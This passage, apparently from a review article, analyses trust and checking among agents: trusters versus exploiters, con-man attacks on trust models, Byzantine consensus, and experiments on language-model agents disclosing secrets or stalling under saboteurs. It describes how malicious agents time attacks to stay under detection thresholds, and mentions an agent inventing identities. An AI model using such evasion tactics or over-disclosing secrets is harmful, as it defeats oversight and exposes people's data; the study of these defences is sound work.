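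Suppose there are 50 rounds, θ is 3 and each check takes 0.25 off the truster's score. Against an exploiter, a truster that checks one round in four is exploited in 4.0 rounds on average, compared with 21.3 for one that checks one round in twenty-five. The truster that checks less often scores 47 × (0.25 − 0.04) × 0.25, or 2.47, more over the game with an honest partner. With an exploiter it scores 13.0 less, ending on −25.5 instead of −12.5. By the break-even rule, checking less often is better only if more than about 84 per cent of partners are honest.

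The table extends the calculation to other rates of checking.

| Checks after trust is reached | Exploited rounds | Total with an honest partner | Total with an exploiter | Average, 10% exploiters | Average, 30% exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every round (Tit-for-Tat) | 1 | 37.5 | −10.5 | 32.7 | 23.1 |
| 1 in 4 | 4.0 | 46.3 | −12.5 | 40.4 | 28.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 9.9 | 48.1 | −16.9 | 41.6 | 28.6 |
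| 1 in 25 | 21.3 | 48.8 | −25.5 | 41.4 | 26.5 |
| never | 47 | 49.3 | −44.8 | 39.9 | 21.1 |

Constant checking does badly even when three partners in ten are exploiters, because it spends 12.5 on every honest partner to prevent a few rounds of exploitation by the others. Most of the benefit of checking comes from doing it occasionally. (The formulas leave out the cost of the check that uncovers the betrayal, but including it would lower a truster's total by no more than 0.25.)

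These results depend heavily on how much a check and an exploited round each reduce an agent's payoff. If a check reduces it by 0.05 instead of 0.25, checking one round in twenty-five is better than checking one in four only when fewer than about 3 per cent of partners are exploiters. If a check still reduces it by 0.25 but each exploited round reduces it by 10 instead of 1, the threshold is about 1.4 per cent. Software agents that can check each other's work with little effort, or that have a lot to lose, should therefore check much more often than the agents in the example.

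The truster also wastes checks on an exploiter it has already caught. When it checks one round in four, it loses 4.0 to exploitation and 10.75 to these unnecessary checks. A real agent could often leave once it caught the exploiter. In that case, the truster that checks less often would do better only if fewer than about 12.5 per cent of partners were exploiters, because leaving helps most when the truster discovers the betrayal early.

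Unlike more frequent checks, a longer probation delays exploitation without shortening it. When the truster checks one round in four, raising θ from 3 to 10 gets it seven more rounds of cooperation from an exploiter, followed by the same 4.0 exploited rounds. The truster ends up 7.0 better off with an exploiter and 1.3 worse off with an honest partner. This works only on exploiters patient enough to wait for the threshold. Han and colleagues also assume that exploiters know exactly when trust begins, which they describe as the worst case for trusters, and they advise agents to keep their thresholds secret.

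The checks may also deter some exploiters. An opportunist that has just gained a truster's confidence can earn 47 over the remaining 47 rounds by cooperating. If it defects for good, it earns 2 in each exploited round and nothing afterwards, for a total of 8 when the truster checks one round in four and 42.7 when it checks one in twenty-five. Permanent defection earns more than cooperation only if checks are rarer than about one round in 29. But an exploiter that went back to cooperating once the truster noticed would do better, because Tit-for-Tat resumes cooperation with any partner that does so. Net of its own checks on the truster, it would earn about 47 when the truster checks one round in four, roughly the same as an honest agent, and about 60 when the truster checks one in twenty-five.

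None of this would deter a malicious agent, which may not care about its own payoff. The exploiters in both papers spread or die out according to their payoffs, so the models describe opportunism. The checks also happen after the fact, so they can limit a long series of small betrayals but can't stop a saboteur that needs to get only one bad repair into the product, whatever the value of p.

### When trust raises cooperation

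Both papers simulate evolution in a population of 100 agents to find out which strategies would last. An agent compares its payoff with another agent's and is more likely to copy the other's strategy if the other earns more. Occasionally an agent tries a new strategy at random. Both papers then calculate the share of time the population spends using each strategy.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tit-for-Tat does well when checking a partner has no cost, but declines sharply as the cost rises. Han and colleagues found that trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy for monitoring costs up to about 0.3. At high costs, agents that always defect dominated most of the time. Adding the two trust-based strategies still raised the overall frequency of cooperation, even when the cost of a check was nearly as high as the cost of cooperating.

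Their results also show that trusters do best at an intermediate level of checking, as in the table. Trusters that checked too rarely lost out to Tit-for-Tat when checks reduced payoffs only slightly, to exploiters when the reduction was moderate, and to permanent defectors when it was large. When the reduction was slight and trusters hardly checked, exploiters multiplied, and the whole population cooperated less than it would have without any trusters. Tit-for-Tat alone would have kept the exploiters out with little loss of payoff.

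In games averaging 20 rounds, Han and colleagues varied the stakes by scaling every payoff except the cost of a check. At a tenth of the normal stakes, checking cost more than cooperation was worth, and most agents defected. At a thousand times the normal stakes, trusters almost disappeared and exploiters dominated, because exploiters gained more from a few rounds of betrayal than trusters could make up in the rounds left. In longer games, trusters remained the most common even at high stakes. An agent with a lot to lose should therefore be slower to relax its checks in a short relationship than in a long one.

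Cooperation can rise even when honest agents are not doing well. In the short games with very high stakes, it rose although there were hardly any trusters. The increase came from exploiters, which, unlike agents that always defect, cooperate for the first few rounds to win trust.

Perret and colleagues extended the analysis from the Prisoner's Dilemma to the Stag Hunt and the Snowdrift game. In the Snowdrift game, an agent does best by exploiting a cooperator, but cooperating with a defector is better than mutual defection. For example, a stranded driver would rather clear the road alone than stay stuck. Trust-based cooperation was common in all three games, but it raised the level of cooperation mainly where the temptation to defect was high, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It had little effect on the level of cooperation in the Stag Hunt as long as nobody made mistakes.

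In the Stag Hunt, an agent gains nothing by deserting a partner who cooperates, so checking is useful mainly for getting cooperation started. Once most agents hunt stag, those that always cooperate do just as well in the hunt and lose none of their payoff to checking, so they gradually replace the agents that check. This is efficient among ordinary hunters, but it leaves few agents that would notice a malicious partner abandoning them on purpose.

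Some evidence suggests that people behave like the trusters in these models. Perret and colleagues describe an experiment with a trust game like the one with the videos of strangers, but played over many rounds with the same partner. When participants had to pay to find out what the partner had done with their money, they checked less often than when the information was free, and less often in later rounds than in earlier ones. The experiment covers only one game, and people may also check less because they get tired or bored.

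### Accidental defections

An honest agent sometimes defects by mistake, as when a delivery goes astray or a program crashes halfway through a task. Tit-for-Tat handles these mistakes badly. If one of two Tit-for-Tat players defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, the first copies that defection in the round after, and they keep taking turns defecting. With the payoffs above, they average 0.5 per round instead of 1 until another mistake breaks the pattern.

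A truster often fails to notice an accidental defection, so it does not retaliate, and in effect it forgives the partner without having to tell an accident from a betrayal. If a partner defects by accident in 2 per cent of rounds, an agent that always checks has a 61 per cent chance of seeing at least one defection over 47 rounds. A truster that checks one round in four has a 21 per cent chance, and one that checks one round in twenty-five has a chance of less than 4 per cent.

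In the simulations by Perret and colleagues, accidental errors made trusters less common and permanent defectors more common, but trusters still made up a considerable share when agents made errors in 5 per cent of rounds. Error rates of up to 10 per cent did not reduce trust's contribution to cooperation, and sometimes increased it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the contribution was largest when agents made errors in about 2 to 3 per cent of rounds. In the Stag Hunt, trust raised cooperation when agents made errors, although it had made little difference when they did not.

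How often an agent should check its partner depends on the game. When Perret and colleagues lowered the chance of a check from one in four to one in twenty-five, cooperation rose in the Stag Hunt and the Snowdrift game but fell in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Where betrayal was tempting, the protection that checks provided apparently outweighed the conflict they caused.

A hostile agent can exploit the same tolerance. If it defects once and then returns to cooperating, a truster that checks one round in four has a 75 per cent chance of missing the defection. Even if the truster catches it, the defection looks exactly like an honest partner's accident.

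### Betrayal in cycles

The model has other limits that affect how a hostile agent would behave. Perret and colleagues fix θ and p in advance, so agents cannot adjust them with experience. Checks are always accurate. Once a truster has seen a defection, it never relaxes its checks on that partner, whereas people often rebuild trust. Perret and colleagues expect that letting trust return could increase cooperation over time but would also allow more cunning exploiters. These exploiters would have to behave well for a long time between betrayals, which might favour agents with longer probations and more frequent checks.

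Amirali Salehi-Abari and Tony White had already studied such exploiters in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*. Their "con-man" cooperates a fixed number of times, defects once, and repeats the cycle, possibly for ever. They introduced it with a story about a baker who buys 50 kilograms of flour a day from a miller. After ten good deliveries she doubles the order, and the miller sends bad flour at the full price. She cuts the order back to 50 kilograms, but after another ten days of good flour she doubles it and is cheated again. She notices each betrayal but treats it as a single event, so she never sees the pattern.

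The con-man exploits the way trust models calculate a partner's score. Many models keep a running estimate based on counts of good and bad encounters, like the learner in the section on excessive distrust. To keep such a score at a level T, a con-man needs T/(1 − T) good encounters for every betrayal. According to *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (Salehi-Abari and White, 2010), 4 good encounters restore a score of 0.8, 9 restore 0.9 and 19 restore 0.95. The con-man does not need to know any of the model's settings, and the number of good encounters needed for each betrayal never rises.

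The damage is limited when all deals are the same size. Suppose a good deal earns an agent 2, a betrayal loses it 8, and the agent cooperates only with partners that score above 0.8. The victim then gains 8 from four good deals for every 8 it loses to a betrayal, so in the long run it does no worse than if it had refused to deal. But the victim loses heavily if the con-man can save the betrayal for a larger deal, as the patient saboteur does after a series of small trials. An agent that raises the stakes as its trust grows, as the baker did, gives the con-man this opportunity.

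Making a model more sensitive to recent behaviour does not solve the problem. FIRE, a trust model that gives old experiences less weight, has a setting for how quickly they fade. When Salehi-Abari and White made them fade quickly, a betrayal sharply lowered the con-man's score, but the con-man also needed fewer good encounters to recover. Reaching a score of 0.8 took about 4.4 good encounters, compared with 7.8 when experiences faded slowly.

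Making trust fall faster after betrayal than it rises after cooperation helps only up to a point. In a model by Yu and Singh, trust rises at a rate α after cooperation and falls at a rate β, a negative number, after a defection. A con-man needs ln(1 + β)/ln(1 − α) good encounters to recover from each betrayal. With α at 0.025 and β at −0.35, he needs 17, which is a lot, but the number doesn't increase however often he betrays.

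Salehi-Abari and White's own model, AER, makes the price rise. After every defection it reduces α, so that trust returns more slowly, and makes β more severe, so that the next defection does more damage:

new α = α × (1 − |β|)

new β = β − γ(1 + β)

The constant γ sets how fast the penalty grows. Suppose α starts at 0.1, β starts at −0.2 and γ is 0.1. Under Yu and Singh's fixed rates, the con-man would need 3 good encounters after each betrayal. Under AER, the con-man needs 4 after the first betrayal, then 8, 15, 30 and 66 after the next four.

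In *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, Salehi-Abari and White give full proofs that this number always increases under AER, so no fixed cycle can work for ever. They also show that con-men can indefinitely exploit FIRE, Regret, Yu and Singh's model, and the models based on counting. The proof for AER applies to a version in which α and β change only when the partner defects. In the original, more forgiving version, α recovered while the partner cooperated, so the guarantee does not cover it.

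The unforgiving version would heavily penalise honest partners for mistakes. A partner that makes one mistake in every fifty encounters will have made five after about 250. It then needs 66 good encounters in a row to regain its former standing, and has about a 26 per cent chance of managing that. AER would thus gradually shut out a partner that is honest 98 per cent of the time, which is too distrustful for most settings. AER also does nothing about the first betrayal, which Salehi-Abari and White do not try to prevent, and a con-man that can return under a new name starts again with a clean record.

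### A tournament of trusting agents

*Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Babashov and Gini, 2026) tested agents that learn from experience and choose their moves using an estimate of their opponent's trustworthiness. Each agent played 25 rounds against each of 47 established strategies, with results averaged over five runs. The opponents included simple deterministic rules such as Tit-for-Tat, probing strategies that defect to see whether the other player retaliates, and deceptive strategies that mostly cooperate but sometimes defect. Agents could see their opponents' moves without penalty, so the experiment compares ways of estimating trust, not how often to check.

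One agent relied only on its own experience, another relied only on reports from other agents, and a third combined the two but discounted doubtful reports. A fourth tried to infer whether its opponent was a cooperator, a reciprocator or a defector. The fifth, which Babashov and Gini call adversarial, spread false reports. The scores are average totals per match, where steady mutual cooperation would earn 75.

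| Agent | All opponents | Deterministic | Probing | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own experience and reports | 63.3 | 66.0 | 50.4 | 56.6 |
| Reports only | 63.3 | 66.0 | 50.4 | 56.6 |
| Own experience only | 61.4 | 66.0 | 33.2 | 55.3 |
| Inferring the opponent's type | 53.6 | 51.4 | 34.8 | 57.4 |
| Adversarial | 45.2 | 40.2 | 46.8 | 49.4 |

The agent that relied on its own experience did well overall but scored only 33.2 against probing strategies, which may have exploited it before it learned what they were. The adversarial agent scored 46.8 against the same opponents. Babashov and Gini attribute its results to a tendency to defect, which protected it from some exploitation but kept it from earning the rewards of cooperating with everyone else. Against deterministic opponents, it scored 26 points less than the agent that relied on experience.

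Only some of these differences are statistically reliable. The adversarial agent did worse than the three highest-scoring agents by a margin that is unlikely to be chance. The gap between relying on experience and using reports could easily be chance, so the experiment gives no firm reason to prefer either. The two agents that used reports have identical scores in every column, so it is also unclear whether combining reports with experience added anything. Babashov and Gini gave some agents extra components for planning ahead and for spreading trust through a network, but they did not test the agents with each component removed, so their results don't show how much of the performance came from trust.

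The payoffs probably favoured trusting agents as well. An exploited player got 0 and each player lost 1 when both defected, which makes the game a Snowdrift game and not a true Prisoner's Dilemma. In any single round, an agent whose partner was sure to defect did better by cooperating than by defecting too, so misplaced trust did less harm than it would have in the games that Han and colleagues studied. A high score also doesn't prove good conduct. Babashov and Gini point out that an agent could build up trust, defect in the last round and finish ahead of one that cooperated throughout.

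## Filtering suspect agents out of group decisions

An agent that distrusts one partner can check it or leave. A group has a harder task when all its honest members must act on the same result and nobody knows which members are lying. For example, several computers may have to agree on whether a payment went through, or a line of cars may have to agree on a common speed.

### Agreeing on one order

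Byzantine agents are named after the version of this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Generals of a Byzantine army surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, but some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

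If one of three generals is a traitor, they cannot guarantee both that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander and that loyal lieutenants all act alike. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the order was to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander is the traitor and gave each lieutenant a different order, Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages either way, so he must attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

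Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, the true order still wins by two to one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three versions and make the same choice.

In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors. If 3f generals were enough, three generals could each simulate f of them and tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement requires just as many members, for example when the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of each other.

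This protection requires extra messages even when nobody lies. To tolerate more than one traitor, the lieutenants must also report what the others told them, what the others said they had heard, and so on. The table shows how many messages the algorithm of Lamport and colleagues needs to deliver one order in the smallest group that can tolerate a given number of traitors.

| Traitors tolerated | Agents needed | Messages if all trust the commander | Messages with protection |
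|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 3,609 |

If all ten generals have something to report, they repeat the procedure ten times and send about 36,000 messages in total. Later algorithms need far fewer messages, but none can guarantee agreement among fewer than 3f + 1 agents unless the agents sign their messages.

Signatures help because they stop a traitor from lying about what someone else said. A commander who sends contradictory orders leaves his signature on both, and the lieutenants discover the contradiction when they compare the orders. If nobody can forge a signature, the loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are. But both methods assume that each general knows who sent a message. Without signatures, an attacker that can invent identities, as the agent in the AISI incident did, could make up a third of the group by itself and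 break the guarantee.

A group can also agree on a false result. Lamport and colleagues explain that a faulty sensor may supply a meaningless value, and their algorithm ensures only that every computer uses the same value. For important inputs, they recommend using several sensors, but the group must then combine readings that differ.

### Dropping extreme reports

Suppose eight agents report 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 30. Their mean is 13.6. A trimming filter discards the highest and lowest reports before averaging, which leaves 10, 11, 11, 12, 12 and 13, with a mean of 11.5.

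If the 30 is a lie, the filter works well. The seven honest reports average 11.3, so the filtered result is off by 0.2 and the plain mean by 2.3. The liar could move the plain mean as far as it liked by reporting a larger number, but no number would move the filtered result outside the range 11.0 to 11.5.

But the 30 may also come from an honest agent that is the only one to see a danger. If the reports are temperatures from different rooms, that agent may be the only one near a fire, and the filter throws away the only report that matters. The plain mean is little better, since 13.6 would not alarm anyone either. Trimming suits agents that measure the same thing with different errors, but when agents observe different things, any average can hide what one of them has found.

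The group can avoid part of this dilemma by using the filtered value for routine decisions and sending someone to investigate the discarded report. If an ignored fire does 100 times as much harm as an investigation, investigating is worthwhile when more than one in a hundred such reports is true. A malicious agent could still waste the group's time with false alarms, but this would do much less damage than an ignored fire.

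The filter also depends on a good estimate of the number of liars. If the agent that reported 13 also lies and reports 30, dropping one report from each end gives 14.3. Dropping two from each end brings the result back to 11.5, but the group then discards half its reports, even when everyone is honest.

Overestimating the number of liars does more harm in a network where each agent hears only its neighbours. An agent that has three neighbours and prepares for two liars among them may end up ignoring all three. Ballotta, Como and colleagues (2022) explain in *Can Competition Outperform Collaboration?* that underestimating the number lets liars mislead honest agents, while overestimating it can prevent the group from ever agreeing. The known guarantees for trimming require a densely connected network, and checking whether a large network is dense enough is computationally infeasible.

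### Holding on to one's own value

Agents in a network often average their values repeatedly so that information spreads from neighbour to neighbour. This makes a liar that never changes its report more dangerous, because the honest agents move towards the reported value in every round. If the seven honest agents in the example keep averaging with a liar that always reports 30, they will all end up at 30 instead of 13.6.

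Ballotta and colleagues propose that each agent keep some weight on its own starting value instead of discarding anyone's report. In every round, an agent calculates

new value = λ × own starting value + (1 − λ) × average of its neighbours' current values

With λ = 0, the agent relies entirely on its neighbours, and with λ = 1 it ignores them. The parameter therefore measures caution, although Ballotta and colleagues call it "competition" even though the agents are not trying to beat each other.

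The next table shows the result of applying the rule to the eight agents, measured as the average squared distance between the honest agents' final values and 11.3, the mean of their starting values. For simplicity, each agent averages all eight current values, including its own.

| λ | Error when the liar repeats 15 | Error when the liar repeats 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8 | 350 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 39 |
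| 0.5 | 0.44 | 4.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

Most of the error comes from the liar when λ is small, but when λ is large it comes from the honest agents ignoring each other, so that their individual errors no longer cancel out. The best λ is about 0.5 against the modest lie and about 0.9 against the large one. A bigger group needs less caution. With 99 honest agents whose starting values vary as much as these do, and one liar repeating 15, the best λ is just under 0.2.

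Ballotta and colleagues prove that the best λ lies strictly between 0 and 1 if the agents' starting values are uncorrelated. If the values are correlated, their proof also requires neighbours to give each other equal weight and the misbehaviour to be disruptive enough. The best λ approaches 1 as the lies become more extreme. In simulated networks of about 100 agents, most with three or four neighbours, the best value was often between 0.1 and 0.2. It rose faster when several misbehaving agents surrounded the same honest one, which could then get little reliable information from its neighbours.

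They also compared their rule with a standard trimming filter and with a method that stores all past messages and takes votes on them. The simulations used 100 agents, two to twenty of which misbehaved. Their rule kept the error lower than either method did, but the test favoured it. They chose mostly sparse networks, where the other methods perform poorly, and they set λ using the expected strength of the attack, which a real group would rarely know. The error stayed small for values of λ near the best one, so a rough guess may be good enough.

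The misbehaving agents in the model broadcast a fixed false value plus random noise. Ballotta and colleagues leave attackers that adapt to the defence for later work. Honest agents also never fully agree if λ stays constant above zero. This may not matter for a temperature estimate, but cars in a convoy need to settle on one speed.

### Caution that fades with evidence

A later protocol lets robots begin cautiously and rely on each other more as they learn which neighbours are genuine. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, keep the weight λ but let it shrink over time, for example according to

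λ at time t = c × e^(−γt)

where c is the starting weight and γ sets how fast it fades. The robots also judge each neighbour from its radio signal. Every transmission gives a reading between 0 and 1, which averages more than 0.5 for honest robots and less for malicious ones. A robot adds up how far the readings from a neighbour are above or below 0.5, and ignores the neighbour while the total is negative.

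Single readings are unreliable. In the simulations, they averaged 0.60 for honest vehicles and 0.43 for malicious ones, but varied a lot. By a normal approximation, a vehicle needs about 47 readings before the chance that it still trusts a given malicious neighbour falls to 5 per cent. With λ = e^(−0.05t), the weight on the vehicle's own starting value falls to a half after 14 rounds and to a tenth after 46, so it stays somewhat cautious for about as long as it is unsure which neighbours to trust.

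Ballotta and colleagues prove that the honest robots will eventually agree, with probability 1, however many malicious robots there are. This requires that the honest robots can reach one another without relying on malicious ones, that the readings are right on average, that all values stay within a known range, and that λ fades to zero. The value they agree on may still differ from the one they would have chosen without malicious robots, because false values influence them before they identify the senders. The more slowly λ fades, the smaller this difference is, but the longer agreement takes.

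In the simulations, two convoys of five vehicles merged and had to agree on a speed while three malicious vehicles broadcast a constant false value. In an earlier method, the vehicles collected signal readings for a fixed period before they started averaging. When this period was a few rounds too short, the error rose significantly. With λ = e^(−0.05t), the vehicles ended up much closer to the ideal speed without much delay. The earlier method would also work with a long enough wait, but the vehicles cannot know in advance how long to wait.

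This protocol judges a robot by its signal instead of the number it reports, so it need not exclude an honest robot that reports 30 when the others report about 11. But a normal signal does not prove that a report is true. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (Akgün, Aydın and colleagues, 2025) describes readings of a signal's uniqueness and direction. These can expose a robot that invents identities or lies about its position, but probably not one that has a single genuine identity and misreports its measurements.

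### Updating beliefs about teammates

Agents also have to decide how to act around a suspect, not just whose numbers to use. *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou, 2022) describes a method in which each robot gives every other robot a trust score based on how it moves. The more a robot trusts another, the faster it may let the safety margin between them shrink. If the margin is 10 metres, a the trust score that sets the rate at 0.1 per second lets the margin shrink by at most 1 metre per second, while a rate of 0.5 allows 5. A robot that trusts another can therefore slow down to let it pass instead of making a long detour. The rule never allows the margin to fall below zero, however high the score, although the proof assumes that a robot can accelerate and brake as hard as it needs to.

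*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Simin Li and colleagues, ICLR 2024) extended this kind of updating to reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Earlier methods often trained every agent to expect the worst from its teammates, which protects against traitors but makes cooperation with honest teammates harder. The paper's agents can't directly see whether a teammate is loyal, so they form a belief about it, update the belief as they watch the teammate act, and choose their own actions accordingly.

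Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a teammate is malicious. A malicious teammate would make a harmful move half the time, and an honest one would do so by accident 5 per cent of the time. After one harmful move, the chance that the teammate is malicious rises to 53 per cent. Three harmless moves then bring it down to 14 per cent. With the earlier gain of 2 and loss of 8, the agent should cooperate while this chance is below 20 per cent, so it withdraws after the harmful move and returns after the three harmless ones. An agent trained to assume the worst would never cooperate. The agent here can regain trust because it still sees what its teammate does after it stops cooperating, unlike the learner in the section on excessive distrust.

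Li and colleagues tested their method in a foraging game and in the combat game StarCraft II, and reported that agents learned to work with allies while resisting an adversary. The method needs a reasonable idea of how malicious agents behave. For example, an agent that expects saboteurs to do harm half the time will quickly come to trust one that does harm only once in twenty moves, because it looks exactly like an honest teammate.

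In later work, Akgün and colleagues let malicious agents exploit this by choosing when to attack based on what they have done before. This defeats a fixed threshold like the one in the convoy protocol. With average readings of 0.60 for honest transmissions and 0.43 for attacks, an agent that attacks in 30 per cent of rounds and otherwise looks honest averages 0.55, so its total keeps rising and its neighbours never exclude it. It could attack in up to 58 per cent of rounds before its average fell to 0.5.

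Akgün and colleagues compare each neighbour with the most trusted one instead of with 0.5. The attacker averages 0.55 and an honest agent 0.60, so the gap between their totals grows by about 0.05 per round. The allowed gap changes over time so that honest agents do not exclude each other because of random variation. Akgün and colleagues prove that the probability of misjudging a neighbour falls almost exponentially. The rate depends on how often the attackers strike, so agents that attack very rarely take longer to identify. Researchers are now also studying how groups of language models reach agreement when some are malicious.

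### When fear of malicious agents helps

So far, the honest agents have all wanted the same thing, but they may also be selfish. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, in *When Selfish Meets Evil* (2006), studied how much damage malicious agents do in that case. Each computer in a network can pay 1 for anti-virus software or risk a loss of L if it catches a virus. The virus starts at a random computer and spreads through every unprotected computer connected to it. Malicious computers claim to have installed the software but have not. An outcome is stable if no selfish computer expects to do better by changing its choice. The "price of malice" compares the selfish computers' total cost in the worst stable outcome with malicious computers to their total cost in the worst one without them.

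The price depends on what the selfish computers know. If they are unaware of the malicious ones, the price grows in proportion to

1 + b²/L + b³/(sL)

where b is the number of malicious computers and s the number of selfish ones. Once b reaches about half of L, the price stays roughly in proportion to L. But if the selfish computers know how many malicious ones there are, though not where, and each tries to limit its own worst case, more of them may install the software. Moscibroda and colleagues call this the Fear Factor. Their theorem for this case says that the price of malice cannot be less than about 0.037, or √π/48. A minimum below 1 leaves room for malicious agents to make the group better off, but does not prove that they do.

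For example, in a ring of 110 computers with L = 11, an unprotected computer in a connected group of k expects to lose k/10, so it will tolerate a group of up to ten. In the worst stable outcome without malicious computers, 10 protected computers separate groups of ten unprotected ones, and the total loss, counting protection, is 110. If one of the 10 is malicious and only pretends to be protected, and nobody suspects it, it connects two of the groups and the total loss to the others rises to 131.

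If everyone knows that one computer is malicious, groups of ten are no longer acceptable, because one false claim could turn two of them into a group of 21. The outcome is stable when 22 computers claim protection, with groups of four between them, since one false claim would then create a group of only nine. The total cost falls to about 60, even though one claim is false. Without the threat, too few computers installed the software, because each ignored how much its protection helped its neighbours. If the selfish computers knew of ten malicious ones, all 100 of them would install the software out of fear, at a total cost of 100, which would remove most of the benefit.

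Fear helps in this game because a computer that protects itself also protects its neighbours. In the Stag Hunt, the same fear would lower the group's result, because a cautious hunter leaves the other without help.

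## What trust and caution do in teams of language-model agents

Language-model agents talk to each other in ordinary text, and their only guidance on whether to trust their partners is often a sentence in their instructions. Researchers can change that sentence, keep everything else about the team the same, and measure how much suspicion harms the team's performance when no member is malicious.

### A warning about saboteurs

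In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of four, eight or sixteen agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number. In every round it proposed a number, gave its reasons, read the other proposals and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it. No agent benefited from any particular number, so none had a reason to hold out for one.

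Some groups read a warning that the network might contain agents trying to prevent agreement, although it contained none. Agents running on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, reached valid agreement in 59.1 per cent of games with the warning and 75.4 per cent without it. They also took twice as long with the warning.

Berdoz and colleagues say their second prompt leaves out any mention of malicious agents, but the prompt they print tells the agents that everyone is honest. The 16-point gap is therefore between a warning and a reassurance, and only deleting the warning might achieve less. The size of the gap is also uncertain. The paper reports 600 games without adversaries, but the twelve combinations it lists, at 25 games each, come to 300. The true gap could plausibly be from 2 to 31 points with 300 games, or from 6 to 27 with 600.

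Besides distrust, using a smaller model or a larger group also made agreement less likely. Averaged over both prompts, Qwen3-8B reached valid agreement in 15.8 per cent of games, compared with 67.4 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Success fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four agents to 33.3 per cent in groups of sixteen.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Even one made valid agreement much rarer. Most failed games ran out of time, and few stopped on an invalid result. This is partly because the malicious agents' instructions counted a timeout as a win, so they did not need to steer the group towards a false number.

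The honest agents could have avoided the stalemate. Even with four malicious agents, the eight honest ones made up two thirds of the group and could have ended the game by voting together. The malicious agents also had to send everyone the same message, whereas the Byzantine generals problem is hard because traitors can send different messages to different generals. If the honest agents had all adopted the median proposal, they would have agreed in one round, although the median might sometimes have come from an adversary. The harm came mostly from indecision, as it did for the Gemini agents in Chen's password game. Berdoz and colleagues tested only two small models from one family and one adversary strategy, so stronger models may cope much better.

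### Trust and disclosure

Agents that hold secrets can also lose by trusting too much. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) paired an agent that holds sensitive information with one that asks for help. In one example, a project manager needs to know what a team costs to prepare a budget. The total payroll is enough, but the agent with the records may add names, salaries and home addresses. Xu and colleagues define over-exposure as revealing anything beyond the minimum the task requires. They ran 1,488 exchanges across 19 invented scenarios, with the holder's trust in the other agent set to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

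The table shows how often each model over-exposed information when Xu and colleagues connected the agents with a software framework called AgentScope.

| Model | Low trust (0.1) | Medium trust (0.5) | High trust (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Most of the increase in over-exposure for GPT and DeepSeek comes between low trust and medium trust, which Xu and colleagues treat as the default. An operator who avoided only the highest trust setting would therefore prevent little of the over-exposure with these models, but most of it with Llama-3-8B.

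Part of the effect is built into the experiment, because the trust setting also controlled how strictly the holder applied its disclosure rules and how much detail it added to its answers. An agent with looser rules will disclose more, so the rise does not show the effect of trust alone. The differences between the four models are more informative, because all four had the same settings.

Xu and colleagues also report that task success rose with trust, but their evidence is weak. The success rates they give for Llama-3-8B are identical to its over-exposure rates, and both measures they define concern disclosure. More trust probably helped some agents finish their tasks, but the experiment does not show by how much.

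Some of the disclosures may have been sensible. In one scenario, a gold company's warehouse is on fire, and an employee asks the manager for the password to help move the gold. The manager cannot move it alone, and the company may go bankrupt if the gold is lost. GPT and DeepSeek never over-exposed information in this scenario at low trust and always did at medium and high trust. Telling a trusted employee the password seems right here, and withholding it would be excessive distrust, but the strict measure appears to count the disclosure as a failure.

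Over-exposure also varied with the software framework. At low trust, DeepSeek's rate was 12 per cent on AgentScope, 26 per cent on LangGraph and 38 per cent on AutoGen. So even with trust set low, an agent could disclose too much in more than a third of exchanges.

Urgent requests led to more over-exposure than openly hostile ones. Over-exposure averaged 41 per cent in emergencies and other unexpected situations, but 20 per cent when the other agent was impersonating someone. Xu and colleagues suggest that impersonation is easier to detect. An agent that becomes careful only when a request looks hostile would therefore still disclose too much in many cases.

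Xu and colleagues tested two defences. The first splits a secret among several agents so that none can reveal all of it. At high trust, this reduced Llama-3-8B's over-exposure from 71 to 38 per cent, but at low trust it raised the rate from 5 to 15 per cent, apparently because some of the extra messages counted as exposure under the strict measure. The second defence adds a guardian agent that checks replies before they are sent. It reduced the high-trust rate to 36 per cent and raised the low-trust rate to 9 per cent. Xu and colleagues state that neither defence materially reduced task success, but without a separate measure of success, the size of any reduction is unknown.

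### Two numbers for every defence

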